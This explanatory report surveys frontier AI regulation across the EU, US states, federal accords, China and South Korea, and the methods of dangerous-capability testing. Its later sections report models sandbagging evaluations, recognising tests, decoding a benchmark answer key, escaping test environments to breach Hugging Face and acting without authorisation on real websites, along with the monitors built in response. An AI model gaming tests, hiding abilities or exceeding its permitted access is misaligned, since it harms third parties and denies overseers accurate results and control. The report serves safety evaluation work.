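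The figure of 21 overstates how many companies are doing the tests. Many signatories are small or specialised, and the chapter's commitments apply only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that companies may sign the chapter even if they have no such model and no plans for one.

Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed it as of January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with well over 10²⁵ operations, so Article 55 can bind it without a signature. Meta avoids the Code's list of particular steps, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate. This may give it more freedom and less certainty.

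### The four risks every signatory must assess

A signatory may conclude that most dangers are not systemic for its model and leave them out. It has no such choice about the four that the European Commission calls "specified systemic risks":

- **Weapons.** The model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making them much easier for people who lack expertise.
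- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyber attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to each person.

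The Code lists self-replication among the capabilities that may be a source of systemic risk and, alongside deception and power-seeking, among the things from which loss of control may emerge, but not as a fifth risk in its own right. Signatories must assess loss of control, but the Code does not name a replication test that they have to run. A signatory could try to rely on tests of whether the model deceives its overseers or resists shutdown. That would be hard to defend for a model that is good at operating computers by itself, since it might copy itself elsewhere and make shutdown ineffective. The American commitments of 2023 and the Hiroshima Code had both listed self-replication as a separate danger.

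Misinformation appears mainly as a propensity, the tendency to "hallucinate" (state falsehoods fluently), produce misinformation or obscure sources. False content is also one of the examples a company draws on when it compiles its list. Misinformation only partly overlaps with harmful manipulation. If a political group uses a model to send a million voters individually tailored lies, the company should have considered that under manipulation. But wrong vaccine advice that a model gives a million people doesn't fit that category if nobody is strategically distorting anything, so the company has to decide for itself whether the danger is systemic.

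Intimate images made without consent are the most weakly covered. They appear once, alongside child sexual abuse material, as examples of risks from illegal or harmful content. A signatory must consider them when it compiles its list of risks but can then decide that they don't qualify as systemic. The legal argument for leaving them out is that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and people can make such images with much smaller ones. That test doesn't measure the harm to victims, and it allows a widespread form of online abuse to fall outside the mandatory part of the assessment.

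### Models that never leave the company

A company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. The model could still write flawed security code, help a dishonest employee or copy itself to servers outside the company. EU law should be clearer about whether it requires tests at that stage.

The argument for coverage starts from the Act's rule that a provider building a model into its own system normally counts as having placed the model on the market once it puts that system into service. The Act makes an exception if the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, the European Commission adds that this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that used such a model in its own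 accounts department would therefore have the same duties as one that sold access to it.

The argument against applying the Act to internal use rests on a different provision. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. AI companies increasingly use their models to do AI research, so a company could describe much of its internal use as research. A company that uses its model only in California could also argue that the Act does not apply, because the Act defines putting a system into service in terms of use in the Union.

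Signatories have accepted more than this minimum. In the Code, "use" includes use by the signatory itself, and the decision on whether to proceed covers development and internal use as well as sale. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or test other models. But the only fixed time for the first full assessment is the model's release. Before then, a signatory may rely on its lighter tests unless they produce worrying results. Coverage is probably weakest for a model that a company keeps permanently for its own research, because no release ever triggers a full assessment.

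### California and New York

California deals with internal use more directly. Under the state's Senate Bill 53, large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

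The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers fewer models than the EU Act. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts the operations used in later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

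The definition of danger is narrower too. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyber attack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight
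- a model evading the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude a lot of harm. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack that causes $2 billion in damage, the clause on cyber attack doesn't seem to apply, because a human was in charge. A thousand separate attacks that each cause $2 million in damage add up to the same total but are not a single incident. The EU's Code could cover both cases under cyber offence. The Californian definition also omits manipulation and online abuse.

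Under the law, a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses whether its models have catastrophic capabilities, applies mitigations and uses outside assessors. The law does not prescribe any test. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outsiders' involvement. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties.

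SB 53 makes a company's own promises legally binding, which the Seoul commitments of 2024 could not do. A company breaks the law if it publishes a plan for elaborate testing of weapons-related risks and then skips the tests. But a vague plan creates few specific obligations, and any company can weaken its plan as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

People outside government may learn more from California's system than from the European Union's, because California requires large developers to publish a summary of results for every new frontier model.

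New York has moved towards the same approach. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a version that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes with lawmakers. She objected in a memorandum that the bill as passed would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the original article with one modelled on California's law. Lawmakers give their aim as "to create more transparency" in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

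The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The final version adopts California's definition of covered models but keeps several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk explains that large developers will have to publish and follow risk-management frameworks. They will also file disclosure statements with a new state office and help pay for its work. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

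New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write further rules, so the duties could become more specific than California's.

Both state laws face pressure from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. The White House has also proposed legislation to override state AI laws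 without creating a new regulator. Congress had not enacted it as of July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The US federal government's measures are voluntary. Under a June 2026 order, developers can give national security agencies early access to models with strong cyber capabilities, but the agencies gain no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

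On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that they agreed to establish:

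- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and any unintended access to other people's systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

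The concern about unintended access followed incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models reached beyond their test environments. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that when the administration's AI task force began work in October, it told companies to report such incidents.

The accord contained no dates at first. After a meeting with the task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a first board committee review by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company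 could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract.

An auditor under the accord checks whether the company's controls work as intended, possibly by reading procedures and logs, while an evaluator under the EU's Code tries to find out what the model can do. The accord permits either approach, and the companies have not promised to publish the findings. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirement. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report from the news outlet Semafor that calls it "nonbinding".

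Several bills in Congress would go further than the accord by giving the government legal powers over developers. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers take part in a federal testing programme before deploying their most advanced models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three newer proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

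- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the government these powers without setting binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

None of these had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

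### China

China has required some testing of generative AI since August 2023, earlier than the EU, but mostly for a different purpose. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China, a clearer exemption for internal models than any in EU law.

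A 2024 technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee describes the assessment. The company compiles a set of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 content and security risks, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. This test has a pass mark, which the European Code lacks. But it measures only whether the model produces forbidden content, so a model capable of hacking into a bank's computer systems could easily pass.

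The same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 2.0 in September 2025, covers frontier risks such as misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. It is not legally binding. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a more specific *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. This framework is also voluntary, and it sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross, much like the risk tiers in the EU's Code.

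As of December 2026, China has no general AI law. Its published rules require companies to test content and disclose the results to the authorities, but offer only recommendations on weapons, cyber attack and loss of control. Regulators also have considerable informal power over domestic companies, and may well ask for tests of dangerous capabilities without publishing the request.

### South Korea

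South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the government set by decree. The company responsible must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The Korean duty is closer to Article 55 of the EU Act than to the American state laws, because it requires a company to assess the risk, not merely describe how it does so. Unlike the EU Act, the Korean article does not mention model evaluation or adversarial testing, and it does not list dangers. A company can hardly assess the cyber risk of an advanced model without testing it, but the Korean Act leaves more room to argue about which tests are necessary. The company does not have to publish the results.

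Enforcement is mild. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so none are likely before late January 2027. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, the damage to its reputation from defying the ministry would matter far more than the fine.

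### What each rule requires

| Rule | Testing | Disclosure of testing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Required | Mainly to the regulator | In force; the Commission can enforce it |
| California, SB 53 | As set out in the company's own framework | Public summary of results | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | As set out in the company's own framework | Public documents and filings with the state | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
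| White House Accord | Monitoring and audits promised | To the company's board | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December |
| Bills in Congress | Government evaluations proposed | Varies by bill | Not enacted |
| China, generative AI measures | Required for content | To the regulator | In force |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Recommended | No duty | Voluntary |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Risk assessment required; no tests named | To the ministry | In force; grace period on fines |

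The hypothetical model with 5 × 10²⁵ training operations would need the full European assessment. It would fall below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea, and in China it would face content tests if the company offered it to the public there. With four times as much computing (2 × 10²⁶ operations), the model would also fall under the Californian and South Korean rules, and under New York's from January. The company could largely reuse the same weapons, cyber and loss-of-control tests for all of these rules. Its work on harmful manipulation would still be specific to Europe, because neither the Californian nor the South Korean rules list that risk.

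## Accurate measurement and safe test environments

When a company uses the same tests to comply with several laws, any flaw in those tests affects every assessment. The company may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards if the tests underestimate what the model can do. Overestimates may lead it to hold back a harmless model or spend months on unnecessary protections. Some of the conditions that make a test accurate also make it dangerous to run.

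### The Code's standards

Appendix 3 of the European Commission's Code explains how to run full model evaluations. It sets three requirements taken from experimental science: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

A test has internal validity if its result is correct for the conditions in which the testers ran it. For example, if the software that carries a model's commands to the practice server keeps cutting them short, the model can fail a hacking task that it has the skill to complete. To guard against such errors, the Code suggests using large enough samples, repeating runs under varied conditions, reading transcripts closely, and keeping test questions out of the training data.

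A test has external validity if its result is a reasonable guide to what the model would do elsewhere. Developers can support external validity by recording how the test setting differs from the real one, since these differences can greatly affect the result. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it while working on a hard task. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the software and standing instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Both rates may be correct, but the lower one is relevant to public release and the higher one to whether staff should run the model without these additions in a laboratory.

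Reproducibility means another team can get consistent results from the same inputs, code and conditions. A developer might show this by having outsiders repeat the test, or by giving its code, data and methods to the AI Office.

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed these three requirements for EU evaluations, along with portability, roughly the ease of moving a test to another model or evaluator. They wrote that no standards existed at the time for the quality of such tests. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collected working practices from fields such as psychology, economics and biology. The Code requires validity and reproducibility but not portability, which may be one reason results remain hard to compare across companies.

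Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods to bring out a model's full ability and reduce the risk that it deceives its testers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the Code's examples, including more computing time, better tools, fine-tuning and careful prompts. Testers must at least match the effort that attackers in the developer's own risk scenario could manage. If that scenario has a criminal group with €50,000 and freely available hacking tools, the testers can't stop at a €500 budget and a bare command line. Testing must also match the expected use, so a model that the company plans to sell with a web browser must be tested with one.

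Appendix 3.3 applies similar demands to tests of safeguards, and Appendix 3.4 covers the people who do the testing. A team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being tested. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a PhD or equivalent experience, the design of a widely used evaluation for that risk, and three years of work in a relevant field. The team also needs enough computing power, engineering help and access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards.

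The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, including time to design the test, fix its bugs, run it and analyse the results. This is not a fixed minimum, and the right length depends on the size of the risk and the novelty of the method. Even so, a developer that tested for only two days before launch would find that hard to defend.

### Causes of a falsely low score

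A success on a test shows that the model can do the task, at least under the test conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on capability. A failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to prompt it.

Weak tools are the most common reason that tests underestimate a model's capabilities. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) surveyed improvements that developers can add to a finished model, such as tools and better prompting. Most raised performance on the relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Testers who leave out such improvements are in effect measuring a model trained with much less compute.

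Giving a model too few attempts, or ending them too early, has a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute found that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible limits on how much text the model could process in cyber tests, and results over five attempts for some weapons-related tests. Both choices bring the tests closer to what a patient attacker would do.

Automatic scorers count refusals as failures. If a model succeeds in five of 50 runs, tries and fails in 20, and refuses the other 25, it scores 10%, even though it succeeded in 20% of the runs it attempted. Someone who removes the refusals through further training might get 20%, or less if the model had refused the hardest runs. Testers deal with this by reading transcripts and using versions of the model with little refusal training. They may also ask the developer to switch off filters outside the model. The UK AI Security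 Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has done this as a trusted testing partner, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is harder to find because the transcript may look like an honest failure. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, used ordinary prompts to make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do worse on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on general ones. Meinke and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, tested for sandbagging without asking models to underperform. They let the models come across a document explaining that a high arithmetic score would lead the developers to remove their arithmetic ability, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The result shows that models can sandbag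 without being told to, but because the sums were simple and the reason to fail was obvious, it shows little about how often this happens in real evaluations.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can detect models that hide their abilities. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell which ones did. Reading the models' answers failed because a sandbagging model can convincingly imitate a weaker one, and methods that examine internal signals raised false alarms.

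Further training worked best at recovering the hidden ability. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance, because they already had the ability. A model without it would normally need many examples to learn it. But the training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterward doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters for a capability test, because testers want to know how well the model can do, and the higher score is the better measure of that whatever caused the increase.

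### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. This mostly threatens tests of propensity, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects an observer will pass and then misbehave later. Tests of capability are less affected, because a model that can write working attack code shows that ability whether or not it thinks the target is real, provided that it tries.

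The evidence comes from three kinds of measurement, which give different numbers:

- **Asking the model directly.** Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A score of 0.83 means that, given one test and one real conversation, the model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. People scored 0.92.
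- **Counting spontaneous remarks.** In its 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor.
- **Examining internal signals.** In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural test suite.

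The figures of 13% and 29% come from different models and methods, so they don't show that awareness doubled in a year. They do suggest that counting remarks misses some awareness, because a model can act on a suspicion without mentioning it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose in some tests. This is better evidence than a remark in a transcript because it shows that the suspicion affected what the model did.

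More realistic tests seem to make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI published a study of whether four models would sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably tell its scenarios from real use, according to Nexairi Mentis, a website that summarised the study. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 also raised the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 had. But a sealed test environment can contain clues that its designers overlook. Also in April 2026, AISI described an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) that worked out from inside its test environment which organisation was testing it.

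A model's mistaken beliefs about a test can also change its behaviour. During one of OpenAI's 2026 cyber evaluations, agents read that the test's designers apply an extra check when marking answers, and wrongly assumed that OpenAI's version did the same. Many of the agents already had answers that would have counted, but they kept working for days to pass the check they expected.

### Causes of a falsely high score

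Leaked answers are the best-known cause of inflated test scores. If a test's questions and solutions are online, a model may have been trained on them and can repeat the solutions without being able to solve similar problems. Test designers try to prevent this by keeping questions private or by adding a distinctive string of characters to the test files so that developers can filter them out of their training data.

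Models with web access can also find answers during the test. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this in eleven cases on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts. In nine cases, the model came across answers that others had published online. In the other two, it suspected that the question came from a test, worked out which one, and found and decoded the answer key. Eleven cases barely affect a score based on 1,266 questions, but in a dangerous-capability test with 20 tasks, two leaked answers would account for ten percentage points.

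Simplified settings are a subtler problem. A practice network may have no staff watching for intruders, and the instructions may tell the model that a flaw exists, so it skips the long search a real attacker faces. A multiple-choice biology exam leaves out handling samples and fixing failed experiments. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* notes that a model's score on a set of cybersecurity questions helps predict how it will do on similar questions, but that it is unclear how well the ability carries over to other contexts.

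One test can have both kinds of error. A model tested with poor tools on an undefended network may get a roughly accurate score, but only by luck, and the next model's score could be too high or too low.

### How many runs are enough

Chance can hide an ability even when the tools work and the model is trying. If the true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a string of failures, testers commonly look for the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%:

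(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A model that fails all ten runs of a task could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, which is the 95% upper confidence bound (1 − 0.05^0.1). For larger numbers of runs, the bound after *n* straight failures is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a success rate of 1% takes about 300 failed runs with no successes.

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out (95% bound) | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate shows no success |
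|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |

Retrying also raises an attacker's chance of success. A model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 35% chance of failing all ten. A developer that runs a task ten times and sees no successes may therefore be testing a model that would succeed for most attackers willing to try ten times.

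These formulas assume that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one task tell testers little about other tasks. Suppose a developer runs ten tasks 30 times each. If results within a task have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the sample by

1 + (30 − 1) × 0.5 = 15.5

and the 300 runs carry about as much information on the model's general success rate as 19 independent ones. Adding tasks would help more than adding runs. For a question about one particular task, such as whether the model can find one known flaw, the 300 runs do count in full.

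Running each of 50 tasks 300 times takes 15,000 runs, which would cost $300,000 at an assumed $20 each. AISI has released a tool called optstop that adds runs where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Testers need to fix the stopping rule beforehand, or they could stop once they get the result they want.

### When the test itself can do harm

These points favour testing a model with its safeguards off, good tools, plenty of time and conditions close to a real attacker's. AISI allowed internet access in its cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' filters, and it described both choices as common practice. Thousands of runs also give rare behaviour many chances to appear. If one run in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a developer that makes 30,000 runs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

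Three disclosures in 2026 showed the danger. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment during internal cyber evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In August, AISI reported that agents had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, though it found no resulting harm. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, with minimal real-world impact.

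Missing safeguards were only part of the cause. AISI accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the earlier cases involving Claude, including AISI's, to both a failure of operational security and a fault in the models, which were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The tests therefore revealed a propensity that the testers had not set out to measure.

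### What the testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own.

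AISI's cyber testers used to grant internet access by default for convenience. They now have to justify it each time, and AISI is building controls meant to allow only the access a task needs. Some outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic asked them to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default and to check the isolation before each one. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments for training and testing, which OpenAI had its strongest models attack to find weaknesses.

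Live monitoring is replacing the practice of reading transcripts only after a test, if at all. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspect. When it detects an attempt to break out of the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have called in the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

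Searching old transcripts is a poor substitute, as Anthropic found when it looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The wider search found nothing else as serious, but the January incident was months old by then.

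Redesigning the tasks may prove the most useful change because it improves both safety and accuracy. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the cyber test behind the July incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during it. Impossible tasks seem to push a persistent model towards forbidden routes. They also lower its score. If all 198 were impossible, a perfect model could score at most 78%. AISI now checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and Anthropic asks its partners to do the same.

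Anthropic also wants every prompt to specify which targets and actions are allowed. It recommends writing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because a claim can turn out to be false. In the four incidents, the evaluation's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic suspects that the models then explained away signs that the systems were real.

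Instructions only work if the model obeys them, so testers also need barriers. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting permissions, using access credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing the emergency shutdown.

### What safety costs in realism

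Real attackers would use the internet, but a model tested offline can't look up a newly published flaw or download an unfamiliar tool, so its score may understate what it could do for a criminal. Testers can partly make up for this by putting copies of common software and documentation inside the sealed environment, but they have to guess in advance what the model will need.

Testers can also simulate the outside world. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that others will install. Anthropic has used a second language model to generate the output of every command, so that nothing the tested model does can reach a real system. This method is easy to repeat and suits tests of propensity. It works less well for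 tests of capability, because the simulated output may show an attack succeeding when a real server would have rejected it. If the tested model detects such a mistake, it also has good evidence that it is being tested.

Explicit limits in a test prompt change what the test measures. If the prompt forbids contact with outsiders and the model complies, testers learn that it follows that instruction, but not what it would do for a customer who forgot to include one. Testers can run the test both with and without the instruction, keeping the version without it inside a simulation.

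Live monitoring has a smaller effect on realism, but it can distort scores. Suppose a model would succeed in 30% of runs, and the monitor ends 10% of all runs early at random. If testers count the stopped runs as failures, the score falls to 27%. It falls further if the monitor tends to stop the most inventive attempts. Testers can avoid most of this distortion by reporting stopped runs separately.

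Monitoring also uses computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20%. With the same overhead, computing power that would otherwise cover 300 runs would cover 250, and if none succeeded, the results would rule out success rates above 1.2% instead of 1%. That loss of precision is small compared with the benefit of being able to stop a run before it reaches somebody else's server.

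The loss of internet access is harder to compensate for. A developer that tests offline should treat the score as a lower bound and leave a wider margin below its risk tiers, since the attackers in its scenario will have internet access. For the few questions that developers can't answer offline, Anthropic's August guidance left open the possibility of testing unreleased models online if both Anthropic and the outside evaluator could reliably detect and stop a run that exceeded its permitted limits.

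## Cyber testing

Testers can measure a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks more directly than most other dangerous abilities. They can have it try to break into a practice computer, whereas they can't let it release a pathogen. Breaking in requires a vulnerability and an exploit. A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone do what the system's owner never allowed. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, such as a program that gives an outsider access to private files. Many flaws only crash a program, and turning one into an exploit takes a lot of expert work, if it is possible at all.

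### Single puzzles

The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to find a secret string, the "flag", hidden in a small system with a weakness. Testers can easily repeat these tasks and use them to compare models over several years.

The UK AI Security Institute sorts its puzzles into four levels, the hardest being "expert". According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, with five runs at each puzzle and up to 50 million tokens per run.

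Puzzles leave out much of what makes a real intrusion hard. Each puzzle contains a deliberate weakness, so there is always one to find. The system is small, and each puzzle needs only one or two skills. A real attacker may have to chain dozens of steps across many machines, and an early mistake can make a much later step fail.

### Time horizons

A score of 73% depends on which puzzles the testers chose, so AISI also reports a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a given reliability. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its puzzles and used experts' estimates for the others. It then worked out how each model's success rate varies with task length and found the length at which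 the model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*)

Task length grows about 2.8-fold a year (2^1.5) if it doubles every 8 months, and about 5.9-fold (2^2.55) if it doubles every 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, two years of growth would lead to tasks of about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster rate.

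The faster estimate does not depend on any one model. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold a year. But Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

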